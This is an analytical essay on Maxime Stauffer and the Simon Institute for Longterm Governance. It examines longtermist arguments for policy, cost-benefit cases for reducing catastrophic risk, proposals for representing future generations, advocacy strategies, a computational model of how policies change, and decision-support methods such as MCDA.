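# Maxime Stauffer on Policymaking for Future Generations

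## Who Maxime Stauffer is and what the argument claims

Maxime (Max) Stauffer is a co-founder of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva that works with diplomats and international civil servants. Since about 2020 he has argued, usually with his co-founder Konrad Seifert, that political institutions neglect future generations and the risk of global catastrophe, and that helping policymakers make better decisions is a sensible first remedy. He was still the institute's co-chief executive in March 2026, when Fudan University (2026) published an interview with him. The institute has narrowed its work from catastrophic risks in general to the governance of frontier AI, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, but his argument predates that change and applies more broadly.

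Stauffer and Seifert met in 2014 while studying international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local group in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Stauffer then took up complexity science, the study of systems in which many interacting parts produce unplanned behaviour. He did forecasting research at the Graduate Institute in Geneva and advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on evidence-based policymaking. According to his Manifund biography, he also became a senior officer at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects scientists with the United Nations.

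Complexity science influenced how Stauffer thinks about policymaking. In his 2020 talk *How to guard the guardians themselves*, he described several models of policymaking (a black box, a set of formal procedures, a cycle that runs from agenda-setting to evaluation) and settled on a social network, where policies emerge from interactions between individuals. Someone who sees policymaking this way will tend to look for improvements first in the small teams that draft policies, and only later in constitutions.

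No single book sets out the argument, though Stauffer and Seifert planned one. In the talk, Stauffer described a five-chapter, 50,000-word manuscript, *Long-term Political Decision-Making*, which he hoped to publish by early 2021. It never appeared in that form. Stauffer and Seifert (2021) announced the institute on 29 March 2021 in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* and said they would publish a series of working papers first, to be useful sooner.

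Three papers had gone to journals by 2022, when the Simon Institute reviewed its first year. *Futures* had rejected *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, the joint working paper on how well institutions fit long-term problems. *Government Information Quarterly* had rejected a review of four ways to support policymakers' decisions. *Complexity* had accepted, after major revisions, a computational model of how policies change. The accepted paper was the most technical of the three, and the institute described it as not meant to be directly useful to policymakers. Most of this work is joint. Stauffer gave the 2020 talk, but it presents research he did with Seifert. Both men signed the founding announcement, and Seifert alone replied to readers underneath it. Felix Haas wrote *Our theory of change*, a separate text from April 2021.

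Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, define weak longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. The usual case for either version rests on the premises that people matter morally whenever they live, that there may be enormously many future people, and that we can predictably affect how things go for them. One of the more conservative estimates that Barrett and Schmidt cite for the expected number of future people is 10<sup>14</sup>, or roughly 10,000 for every person alive today.

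A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale. Definitions vary, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. An existential risk is the much narrower risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only about 0.1%. The second figure excludes any disaster from which humanity eventually recovers, even after millennia.

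Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* defines short-termism as the tendency of political institutions to put near-term benefits ahead of larger long-term ones. A government that prefers a benefit now to a smaller one in thirty years is not being short-termist under this definition.

### The 2021 theory of change

A theory of change describes the steps by which an organisation expects its work to achieve its goal. Stauffer and Seifert published one in 2021 that starts from the goal of civilisation's long-term flourishing. They hold that this requires humanity to anticipate and reduce global catastrophic risks and to build systems resilient enough for civilisation to survive.

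This step is hard to reject outright, since a collapsed civilisation is not flourishing, but one can dispute the emphasis. A civilisation could escape every catastrophe and still go badly, for instance under repressive governments that never fall. Barrett and Schmidt treat steering the world onto a better path as a separate way of helping future people. The Simon Institute acknowledged in 2022 that long-term governance could include other problems, such as sustaining progress, and chose to focus on existential risk because it seemed the most urgent.

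The next and boldest premise is that policymaking, in national governments and international organisations, is the most influential form of "explicit value-driven coordination". The qualifiers "explicit" and "value-driven" exclude markets, which may well shape the future more than ministries do, because nobody sets prices in order to bring about a particular kind of world. A law or a treaty, by contrast, usually has a declared purpose. Stauffer and Seifert state the premise without defending it against rivals. Barrett and Schmidt provide some support by pointing out that the United States federal budget for 2022 was roughly $6 trillion, and that states also legislate and hold a monopoly on legitimate violence. This is evidence that policymaking can have large effects, but the premise doesn't address how easily a small outside group can influence it.

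Stauffer and Seifert then describe four things about policymaking that they think people can improve. Public narratives should include future generations and an understanding of human progress over long periods. Institutions need reform so that they take future people's interests into account. Policy agendas have to cover tail risks (unlikely events with extreme consequences) and how they interact. For example, the United Nations agenda for the years after 2030 should include global catastrophic risks other than climate change. Finally, decision-making should rest more on ethics, evidence and sound reasoning, cope with complex systems, hold up under uncertainty and time pressure, and deal better with groupthink and conflicting preferences.

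The institute began with the last of these, decision-making, and expected the capacity it built there to make work on the other three possible. The founders' reasons were mostly about how an outsider gets policymakers to listen. They see policymaking as a long argument in which consensus emerges gradually through interaction, so a newcomer has to take part in the discussions, and offering help with decisions is a way to join them. In-depth work with policymakers also shows what they need and builds a network for sharing proposals later. Public campaigns are riskier, because attention can backfire on an organisation too small to handle it. The founders therefore planned no advocacy campaigns or policy recommendations of their own for the foreseeable future.

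A reader of the announcement, commenting as MichaelA, objected that an organisation could also make specific recommendations quietly to a few well-placed officials. Seifert replied that the institute counted such quiet advocacy as part of building capacity, though its content would stay general for the time being. He expected most of the institute's impact 5 to 20 years out, and conceded that if an existential catastrophe came very soon, the institute could do little beyond helping key people to coordinate.

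However, this starting point doesn't lead directly to the rest of the plan, because better decision-making serves whatever goals the decision-makers already have. An official who learns to handle uncertainty well, but who answers to a minister with an election next spring, may only become better at helping the minister win it. Of the five listed improvements to decision-making, only the first, more grounding in ethics, addresses the goals themselves. The founders would presumably answer that the training matters less for its content than for the trust and contacts it creates. That may be right, but then its success should be measured by whether the contacts later lead to changed agendas and reformed institutions, and satisfied trainees are weak evidence of that.

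### Whether the moral premise holds

Stauffer's argument assumes that governments and international bodies ought to care about the distant future. Most writing on longtermism concerns individuals, such as philanthropists deciding where to give, but Barrett and Schmidt argue that the case for it is stronger for institutions.

Part of their argument is empirical. Institutions command far more resources than any donor. Good institutions help with almost every large problem, known or unknown, and bad ones do harm just as widely. Institutions also last a long time. The US Constitution still constrains decisions, and former colonies still struggle with the institutions that colonisers left behind. Institutions may become even more durable if new technology, such as AI-driven surveillance, lets a regime entrench itself for a very long time.

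The other part concerns familiar objections to the idea that we have a strong duty to do good. One is that an individual's effort often makes no difference where only collective action works, but institutions exist partly to overcome that problem. Another is that such a duty can lead to fanaticism. Suppose a donor can either save a hundred people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives in expectation, ten times as many as the safe option, yet choosing it seems absurd to many people. An individual who tries to influence the far future may be taking this kind of bet, but a large state is not, or much less so, because it has a real chance of changing the outcome.

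Institutions also have no private lives for moral demands to take over, so demanding a great deal of them is less troubling. We expect parents to favour their own children, but we expect legislators to set such attachments aside.

Barrett and Schmidt allow that the worries about futility, fanaticism and excessive demands might still apply to individuals who try to *shape* institutions, and that a nation's partiality towards its own people might count against longtermism. The first caveat bears directly on Stauffer. In the institute's first year, only Seifert worked for it full time, and Stauffer worked for it at most 60%. The argument supports the programme's goal, but even if the United Nations has strong reason to protect future generations, it does not follow that two people in Geneva have a good chance of getting it to do so.

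Shulman and Thornley raise a different difficulty, which is that a democratic government may be unable to use even a sound longtermist argument. Their example starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, which many citizens reject. The argument also demands too much of people now alive, because if the loss is that large, almost any sacrifice they make is worth a minuscule reduction in existential risk. Governments would have to build self-sustaining colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world, ready to restart civilisation, and pay for them by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. No democracy could both adopt and sustain such a policy.

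Shulman and Thornley instead propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) combine to a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. A package of preventive measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a global catastrophe by their definition kills at least five in nine people, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost, and about 80% of that goes to Americans alive today.

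The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this as a low bar, equivalent to averting one catastrophe in every thousand worlds like ours, but it is still a judgement. On their most cautious settings, the costs exceed the benefits if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. On the settings they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs, which leaves a lot of room for error. They also give an argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't rely on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

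They add that a policy along these lines would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures already pass the cost-benefit test, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. For example, if the risk from engineered pathogens is 1% and two safeguards would each halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

If Shulman and Thornley are right, most of Stauffer's programme survives, including help with decision-making, though with a different justification. The case for putting catastrophic risks on policy agendas becomes easier to make, because officials need not accept any view about people in the year 3000. The case for his interest in international bodies also becomes stronger. For a country of nine million people, about the population of Switzerland, the same cautious calculation puts the benefit of the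 whole package at around $18 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. No small state would pay that alone, and Shulman and Thornley note that some measures too expensive for the United States would be worth funding for a coalition.

Shulman and Thornley also keep a role for changing public narratives. They want longtermists to argue their view openly, so that citizens become willing to pay for things that mainly benefit the future, such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. One survey they cite offers some evidence that people's views can change. The share of respondents who judged human extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences.

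Institutional reform is the part open to the objection. The objection applies to a body that could impose costs beyond what present citizens would accept, but an office that speaks for future generations and leaves the decision to elected politicians seems compatible with it. Stauffer and Seifert did not say in 2021 how much weight future people should get. The institute later listed preserving political legitimacy for present generations among its aims. Yet in the same 2022 review, the Simon Institute described a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism" in the United Nations, along with a concern for existential risk. That is close to what Shulman and Thornley fear will put the public off. They want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to asking governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own moral commitments would support. The quiet, insider approach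 makes such a commitment harder for outsiders to check, especially among international civil servants, who, as Seifert observed, have no voters to mobilise.

If Shulman and Thornley's figures are right, the United States spends less on preventing catastrophes than the benefits to its living citizens within ten years would justify, so indifference to future generations cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest two others. People find it hard to grasp how likely and how large a catastrophe could be, and anyone who works to prevent one bears much of the burden but receives only a tiny share of the benefit. Training for policymakers might help with the first problem but not the second, which is a matter of incentives.

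## Why institutions neglect the future and how they might be reformed

Bad incentives are one of many causes of political short-termism. In a chapter of *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), Tyler John and the philosopher William MacAskill sort the research on these causes by whether they lie in what policymakers know, what they want or the institutions they work in.

Even if every politician cared about the future, they couldn't be sure that a policy meant to pay off in thirty years would do so. It might fail for reasons nobody foresaw, or a later government might scrap it. Suppose a ministry can choose between a benefit worth 100 now and one worth 200 after five more elections, and each election brings a 20% chance of repeal. The later benefit is worth only about 66 in expectation, so a government that cared equally about both dates would still take the 100. John and MacAskill call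 this kind of discounting rational, and it is barely short-termism, since the later benefit is smaller in expectation. Better information and firmer commitments would reduce this discounting.

Other errors are harder to excuse. People respond more to vivid risks than to abstract trends, and they overrate their ability to control risks they don't understand. Forecasting also takes more effort than seeing how a recent policy turned out, so officials tend to repeat what worked last time. John and MacAskill suggest that some decision-makers may have assumed COVID-19 would resemble SARS and MERS, rather than forecasting from the new virus's own reproduction number and fatality rate. Voters similarly judge politicians on their recent record, and politicians who know this look for visible results before the next election.

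Researchers broadly agree that politicians value a benefit less merely because it comes later, but they disagree on how much less. Politicians also favour people alive today when they favour themselves, their friends or their community.

Institutions make all of this worse. Elections reward policies that bring quick benefits and defer costs, and so do budget rules that count only the next few years. Politicians depend on companies that also focus on the short term. Round-the-clock news and party polarisation leave little room for careful discussion. Governments also find it hard to bind their successors, so voters may oppose a tax that would pay for future benefits because they expect a later government to spend the money on something else.

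A chapter of Stauffer's unpublished manuscript dealt partly with why institutions are short-termist, but his public remarks emphasise other problems. In a 2020 talk, he described policymakers as short of time, surrounded by information and slow to learn whether their policies worked, with colleagues who interpret the same problem differently. The officials he interviewed knew they needed to improve how they made decisions, but said they had no time to do so. His account says little about elections, which suits an organisation that works with international civil servants, who don't stand for election, but fits national governments less well. John and MacAskill conclude from their longer list of causes that no single reform will be enough.

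### Long-term institutional fit

Stauffer and Seifert's own contribution to the diagnosis is the idea of long-term institutional fit, or how well an institution matches the long-term problems it has to deal with. They introduced it in *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, which argues that institutions need to improve on four dimensions of fit: spatial, temporal, functional and representational. Only the paper's abstract is easy to find today, and it names the dimensions without defining them.

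The idea almost certainly comes from research on environmental governance, though the abstract cites no source. The political scientist Oran Young listed fit among the main practical difficulties for institutions that manage people's relations with their environment, along with links between institutions and differences in scale. For example, a fishing quota that each country sets for itself fits badly with a fish stock that crosses borders. Political philosophers have made a similar point about time. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney describes a deep mismatch between how long problems such as climate change last and how far ahead citizens and politicians look.

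A national health ministry facing the risk of an engineered pandemic can illustrate the four dimensions. The example is not Stauffer and Seifert's, and it uses the dimensions' names in their ordinary sense.

The ministry's spatial fit is poor because its authority ends at the border. It can screen travellers and watch for outbreaks, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory where a pathogen might originate. Its temporal fit is poor if it is funded one year at a time, since stockpiles expire and vaccine research can take a decade. On function, the ministry runs hospitals and buys vaccines, but other departments probably control laboratory security, export licences and the sale of synthetic DNA. Nobody at the ministry is responsible for representing people who might be born in 2080, although an engineered pandemic could prevent them from being born.

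Each mismatch points to a different remedy: a treaty, a ten-year budget, a body that coordinates several departments, or an official who represents future people. This makes the idea useful, because calling a ministry "short-termist" would point to none of them. But the remedies can conflict. If states handed laboratory inspections to an international agency, authority would better match the spread of the pathogen, but decisions would move further from the people who have to live with them. A list of four dimensions doesn't settle how to make that trade-off. It also doesn't explain why a mismatch persists, which requires going back to elections, budgets and habits of mind.

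Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, also criticizes a lack of fit, but in the proposed remedies, which he finds piecemeal, tied to single issues and mostly national. He defends a global constitutional convention, which would match the scale of the problem far better than a reformed health ministry but would be much more difficult to bring about.

After *Futures* rejected the paper on fit, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reported in 2022 that the reviewers' comments had been valuable and that it was working on a revision. It was also discussing the practical implications of the four dimensions with the Swiss government, which it took as some validation of its theory. The government's interest suggests that officials find the vocabulary helpful, but it doesn't show that institutions that fit better also protect people better. To test that,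 someone would have to rate a number of institutions in advance and then see how they coped with an event such as the next pandemic.

### Giving future people a representative

By 2020 Stauffer knew of more than 60 proposed mechanisms for making governments take future generations into account. His examples included an ombudsman (an official who would speak for future people inside government), different voting systems and a new kind of bank to allocate funds. Most of the ideas came from political philosophy, and he said nobody knew which were the most effective. He also expected reform to take a long time because of path dependency, the way past choices limit present ones. For example, a country may have a majoritarian system because of a long tradition or an old monarchy.

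The project *Institutions for Future Generations* aimed to list as many such designs as possible and to judge, among other things, how well each would promote value in the very long run. John and MacAskill pick out four designs, including government-founded research institutes that would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Another is a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and give non-binding advice on behalf of future generations. A third is a posterity impact statement, modelled on environmental impact statements, which would be required for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years.

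The fourth design, which John and MacAskill call speculative, is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future people. Every law would need its approval. Its members, chosen mainly by lot, would receive pensions that depend on how well their decisions had turned out some decades later. In one version, a later upper house sets these pensions, knowing that a still later house will judge it in turn. The scheme is ingenious, but each house is judged after only a few decades, so concern for the year 2500 depends on every house expecting the next one to share that concern.

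John and MacAskill say that the research institutes, assemblies and impact statements have strong evidential support. They are more confident than Stauffer, and the evidence seems to favour his caution. Their best example of a research institute is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. The office gave Congress good advice, but it is less clear whether that advice made Congress look any further ahead, and Congress abolished the office anyway.

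No government has tried a futures assembly of the kind they propose. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, prompted a referendum on removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion and did much to shape its climate plan. This is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can help resolve a political deadlock, but weaker evidence that they would give much weight to people who will live in two hundred years.

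Bodies with stronger powers have not lasted long. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill infer that institutions with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government, and recommend starting with softer ones. Jones, O’Brien and Ryan, in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, compare the Israeli and Hungarian cases with others in Singapore, Finland, Scotland and Wales, and find both successes and failures. With so few cases, in such different political systems, it is hard to tell how much a body's survival depended on its design and how much on who happened to win the next election. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no veto, lasted longer than both commissioners combined, but it didn't survive either.

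### The conflict with present voters

A body strong enough to protect future people may have to overrule the people who vote now. Düvel and Schmidt (2026), in *The obligation to long-term governance*, treat this as a serious objection to a position they themselves defend. (This is Michael Schmidt, not the Schmidt who wrote with Barrett.)

They argue that children and people not yet born, who can't vote yet, have or will have basic rights, and that these rights matter for decisions now. Some threats to those rights, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, require consistent action over a long period, because a late burst of spending can't protect the people concerned. If such action is feasible and its costs are proportionate, a liberal democracy is obliged to take it.

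One of their arguments for the claim about rights starts from the right to have children. That right is worth little if the children will lack basic rights, so a society that protects it must also protect the next generation. The next generation will have the same right, so the duty extends to every generation after it. But the duty is owed only to people who will exist. Extinction would violate the rights of the people it killed, but the argument doesn't show that we wrong anyone if no later generations come into being after a catastrophe, which is the loss that matters most to many longtermists.

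The objection from sovereignty arises because long-term policies have to outlast the politicians who adopt them. Governments can hand powers to agencies that ministers can't easily control, or write limits into a constitution. Düvel and Schmidt mention the former Soviet republics that joined the European Union, which made their reforms harder for later governments to undo. They compare this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the sirens. Unlike Ulysses's ropes, a constitution also binds people who had no say in it. Düvel and Schmidt acknowledge that the next few generations might not have chosen the duties we impose on them, so the conflict is partly between nearer and more distant future people.

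They answer that sovereignty must be weighed against basic rights and doesn't always override them. A small loss of sovereignty may be acceptable if it averts a grave threat, while other cases will be harder to decide. They demand more of people today than Shulman and Thornley do, since they think many may have to accept considerable economic losses to protect the basic rights of a smaller number of future people. But they also count a policy as infeasible if voters would throw out any party that proposed it, and an infeasible policy creates no obligation. In practice, this leaves present voters with a good deal of power over what the state owes future people.

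Most of the reforms that John and MacAskill want soon do well on this test. A research institute can't overrule anyone, and the Irish assembly's proposal on abortion went to a national referendum. The upper house does worse, because a chamber that citizens had not elected could block what they had elected a government to do, on behalf of future people who can't confirm that it has understood their interests. A strong case for such a house would have to show that weaker bodies had failed, and very few countries have tried them for long.

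### Insiders and outsiders

If structural reform is slow, people can still try to influence policy through existing channels. Stauffer said in 2020 that many negotiations invite contributions from experts and civil society, and that policymakers were more open to outside information than he had expected. He favoured educating decision-makers over educating the public. The "small bits of evidence" that he and Seifert had reviewed favoured insider strategies, such as working directly with officials, over outsider strategies, such as public campaigns.

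There is another reason to think a small organisation can be useful in this way. Stauffer and Seifert reported that sympathetic officials welcomed the institute because an outsider can start discussions that officials can't start without risking their careers.

Michael Aird, who had raised the option of quiet advocacy as MichaelA, asked Seifert whether anyone had compared the benefits and harms of past groups that began with public campaigns, quiet advocacy or capacity building. Aird leaned towards the institute's approach, but suggested that public pressure can create opportunities that insiders then use. Voters who care about climate change have given politicians a reason to act on it, and marches seem to have done the same for civil rights. When Seifert said that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise, Aird replied that members of the European Parliament do, as do the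 governments that instruct UN delegates.

Seifert answered that public advocacy creates "windows of implementation" rather than windows of opportunity. Under public pressure, politicians want to be seen to act and will often do whatever looks best at the time. Pressure therefore helps once somebody has worked out a good proposal, and he thought longtermists did not yet have fully developed ones. A campaign is also hard to redirect if its organisers change their minds.

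This is plausible, and the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Seifert isn't against campaigns as such, and he allowed that a group with only one chance might as well try one. But his distinction doesn't fit Aird's examples very well. The civil rights movement changed which bills politicians were willing to consider, as well as pushing through finished ones.

As evidence, Seifert cited findings, mostly from the United States, that an advocacy campaign's budget does not correlate with its success, while an advocate's number of contacts and knowledge of institutions do correlate with performance. He said a systematic review of how academics engage with policy was consistent with this. These findings support the institute's decision to build a network, but they don't compare insiders with outsiders. A large budget can pay for lobbyists as well as marches, and rival campaigns may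 cancel each other out. Well-connected advocates may also do better partly because they know which campaigns to avoid. Seifert said the conclusion deserved more scrutiny, and Aird, who had not yet read the studies, called it only a small update.

The institute later had a more direct example, though it was not responsible for it. Its 2022 review credits personal contacts in the UN Secretary-General's office with helping to bring the term "existential risk" into a major UN report. Insiders can evidently change the wording of official documents. Changing what governments spend is harder, and public pressure may matter more there.

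### A model of how policies change

*A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies* (Stauffer, Mengesha and colleagues, 2022), the paper that *Complexity* accepted, describes a computer simulation meant to explain a pattern researchers have found in the budgets of many countries, where most changes are small and a few are very large. Stauffer and Isaak Mengesha wrote the paper and designed the model, which Mengesha programmed. Seifert was one of four co-authors who contributed comments or earlier work.

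The model consists of simulated policy actors in a network, each with an opinion on a single policy problem. An actor can try to connect with better-placed people, adjust its mix of allies and opponents, or persuade a contact whose opinion is already fairly close to its own. The network affects opinions and opinions affect the network, which is why Stauffer and colleagues call it "coevolving". An actor's chance of success depends on its political capital, which the model calculates as

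political capital = α × β × γ

Here α is the actor's ability, between 0 and 1. β depends on how far its contacts' opinions are from its own, and γ depends on how central the actor is, measured by how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. With the paper's settings, γ is about 3 for the most central actor and 0.15 for the least central. Because the three numbers are multiplied, an able and central actor with no support still achieves little. Success improves an actor's position, which raises its political capital and makes further success more likely.

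In the simulations, actors formed coalitions, and a few actors moved between them and often held central positions. Political capital became very unequal and came in sudden jumps, most of which went to a few actors. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that influential people may do better by seizing opportunities than by exerting constant pressure. They then simulated a "focusing event", such as a crisis, that draws everyone's attention to the problem. For 200 steps, every actor was constantly active and would listen to opinions twice as far from its own as before. The coalitions broke up and reformed, and the actors reached a consensus sooner.

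This fits the institute's strategy of building contacts first and then being ready when a crisis comes. But much of the fit comes from the model's assumptions. The formula for β gives an actor zero political capital if all its contacts agree with it, and the most when their opinions differ moderately from its own, so it is not surprising that actors who bridge coalitions do well. Likewise, a crisis that makes people listen to a wider range of opinions will tend to bring them together. Stauffer and colleagues built the model from theories that already gave well-connected "policy entrepreneurs" an important role, and they describe it as a check on whether those theories are consistent. On that narrower test the result was mixed, because sudden large changes did not arise from the actors' behaviour alone and needed an outside shock.

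The paper acknowledges that the model has not been empirically validated and that some of its settings are somewhat arbitrary. The model covers six to thirty-six months, whereas Seifert expected most of the institute's impact after five to twenty years. It also leaves out elections and voting rules, so it can't be used to compare an ombudsman with a futures assembly, or to test the causes of short-termism that John and MacAskill think most important. Its actors can reach a consensus anywhere on the scale of opinion, so a crisis that helps a well-connected advocate for future generations would help a well-connected coal lobbyist just as much.

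## The cognitive limits of policymakers and what might help

Real officials, unlike the simulated actors in that model, have to read reports as well as trade opinions, and there is far more to read than they can manage. Stauffer and Seifert point out that researchers published more than 100,000 academic articles on COVID-19 in 2020 alone, in *A Very Short Guide to Decision-making on Wicked Problems* (2021), a Simon Institute leaflet for people who work on complex policy problems with no clean solution. Stauffer argues that policymakers need help making decisions because there is more information available than they have the time and attention for.

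The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) formalised the underlying idea of bounded rationality, which is that people decide with limited time, information and mental capacity. Simon objected to mainstream economists' picture of people as rapid calculators of costs and benefits, because information about the alternatives takes time and money to gather and nobody can know the consequences of many decisions in advance. According to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, he argued that people "satisfice" instead of maximising, meaning that they do as well as they think they can, often with rules of thumb such as saving a tenth of their income every month. An official with forty briefing papers and one free afternoon might likewise read only the two from people she trusts, and pick the first option that no other ministry will block.

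Stauffer and Seifert named their institute after Simon because they build on much of his research, which also covered public administration, complexity science and artificial intelligence.

In the 2020 talk, Stauffer said that support should go to improving how policymakers select information and turn it into decisions, "instead of bombarding decision makers with more information", even if the new information is more accurate. His point was about where extra help does the most good, and he still recommended the existing reviews on how to supply evidence well. At the launch, Stauffer and Seifert described a division of labour in which research centres supply information on catastrophic risks and the institute helps policymakers use it.

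Policymakers can have these limits without being ignorant or irrational. Stauffer hesitated over the word "educating" because many of them have PhDs in their fields, and preferred "decision-making support". Using a rule of thumb can be sensible when they have only an afternoon. Briefings are a remedy for ignorance, so well-informed officials with too little time instead need procedures that work within that limit.

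The Simon Institute's guide takes a more critical view of its readers' thinking. It warns them about two plain errors, scope insensitivity (giving problems attention out of proportion to their size) and confirmation bias (picking out information that supports what they already think). The two views are compatible, because a shortcut that works well for everyday problems can fail badly on a catastrophe nobody has lived through.

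Supplying information is also hard to separate from helping people use it. A better-written report, for example, improves the supply and makes the information easier to process. In *Less than 5% of papers on the use of research*, Campbell and Moore (2018) reviewed the literature on how health policymakers use research and found that very few studies had tested whether any intervention worked. Those few studies supported tailoring how researchers present their findings, holding interactive seminars and building organisations' capacity to use research.

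### What officials say about their decisions

Nobody interviewed for the guide saw themselves as the ultimate decision-maker. Stauffer and Seifert concluded that a policy results from thousands of small decisions by many people. If they are right, training one senior official will achieve little, and any useful tool has to work for teams.

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) provides an independent check on Stauffer's account. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international organisations, civil society and companies. One interviewee gave a description very close to Stauffer's, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs who can't think about anything except the next thing.

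But the interviewees also talked a lot about incentives. An intergovernmental civil servant said that the World Bank and the World Health Organization have no incentive to look at risk, because their staff respond to member states' mandates, the news cycle and agencies competing for the same budgets. So even officials who never stand for election have reasons to neglect catastrophes that have little to do with how well they process information. Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles by level and found that participants had named no new ones at the individual level.

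That finding is weaker than it looks, since people notice a bad incentive more easily than their own confirmation bias, and 16 interviews can't represent policymakers in general. Still, the interviews support the earlier point that training does little to fix bad incentives.

### Comparing four strategies

Stauffer and Seifert looked for a review that compared ways of improving information processing in policy settings. They found none, so they carried out their own. From the literature and 30 interviews with technical officers, diplomats and policymakers, they identified 12 strategies, which they narrowed down to four:

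- Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of formal methods for scoring options against several stated criteria.
- Serious games are simulations in which players practise decisions and see the consequences quickly.
- Nudging makes small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as putting the healthier food at the front of a canteen.
- Diversity means mixing backgrounds, levels of seniority or ethnic groups within a team.

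They identified 194 references and reviewed 111 of them, spread fairly evenly over the four strategies. They scored each strategy yes or no on several measures of its effects and its fit. "Effects" covered things that help groups decide well, such as cohesion, participation and a clear process. "Fit" covered how well the strategy suits political conditions, including time pressure, slow feedback and uncertainty about facts and values. They separately rated the evidence for its size, quality, consistency and relevance to politics.

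MCDA and serious games scored much better than the other two on effects and fit. The evidence came out as "medium" for all four, but for different reasons:

| Strategy | Effects and fit | Strengths of the evidence | Weaknesses of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCDA | Good | Many systematic reviews, consistent results, political settings | Lower-quality data and experiments |
| Serious games | Good | Political settings, fairly consistent results | Weak data and experiments |
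| Nudging | Poor | High-quality experiments | Inconsistent results, no political settings |
| Team diversity | Poor | Many experimental studies | Low quality, very inconsistent results, few political settings |

The poor result for nudging partly reflects a lack of research. The studies dealt with simple choices, such as passwords, food and energy use, and none looked at political decisions, so they don't show that nudges fail on policymakers. A broader definition of nudging might also have changed its score, since Nathan and Hyams describe commissioners for future generations as a kind of "institutional nudge". Research on diversity mostly concerned companies, was vague about what "diversity" meant, and found benefits mainly for innovation.

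The criteria also favoured the winners. A facilitated workshop with fixed steps will almost automatically score well on facilitation, participation and clear process, because those are features of the format. Yes-or-no scores also can't distinguish a slight effect from a large one.

Stauffer acknowledged the limits of the work. He and Seifert couldn't tell what would have happened without a given strategy, or whether the resulting decisions were better: "We don't know whether MCDA leads to helping more people". They had to invent a way to compare very different strategies. They covered only a tiny part of the available options and ignored combinations, such as a serious game that includes an MCDA exercise. Teaching officials to use a tool also gives them even more information to process.

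He also conceded that the four strategies are only loosely related to information processing, which seems to me the most serious limitation. The problem he diagnosed is how people select and use information, but the two favoured remedies are mostly ways to organise group discussion.

*Government Information Quarterly* rejected *Strengthening Decisions in Policymaking*, the later paper based on this work. One journal's rejection doesn't prove much, but Stauffer had already said that the synthesis relied mostly on references of "low to mediocre quality", so the ranking is best treated as a reasonable first guess.

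### How MCDA works

In an MCDA exercise, a group defines the problem, agrees on criteria, lists its options and scores each option on every criterion. Weights then determine how much each criterion counts. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of two programmes. Option A expands local clinics, and option B pays for disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles. The ministry scores them out of ten:

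| Criterion | Weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term benefit | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Affordability | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Reducing extreme risk | 0.3 | 2 | 9 |

The totals are:

A = (0.5 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 5.8

B = (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.3 × 9) = 5.7

The clinics (option A) score slightly higher. If 0.1 of the weight moves from near-term benefit to extreme risk, so that each counts for 0.4, option A falls to 5.2 and option B rises to 6.2, which reverses the ranking. Moving just 0.01 would have been enough to reverse it.

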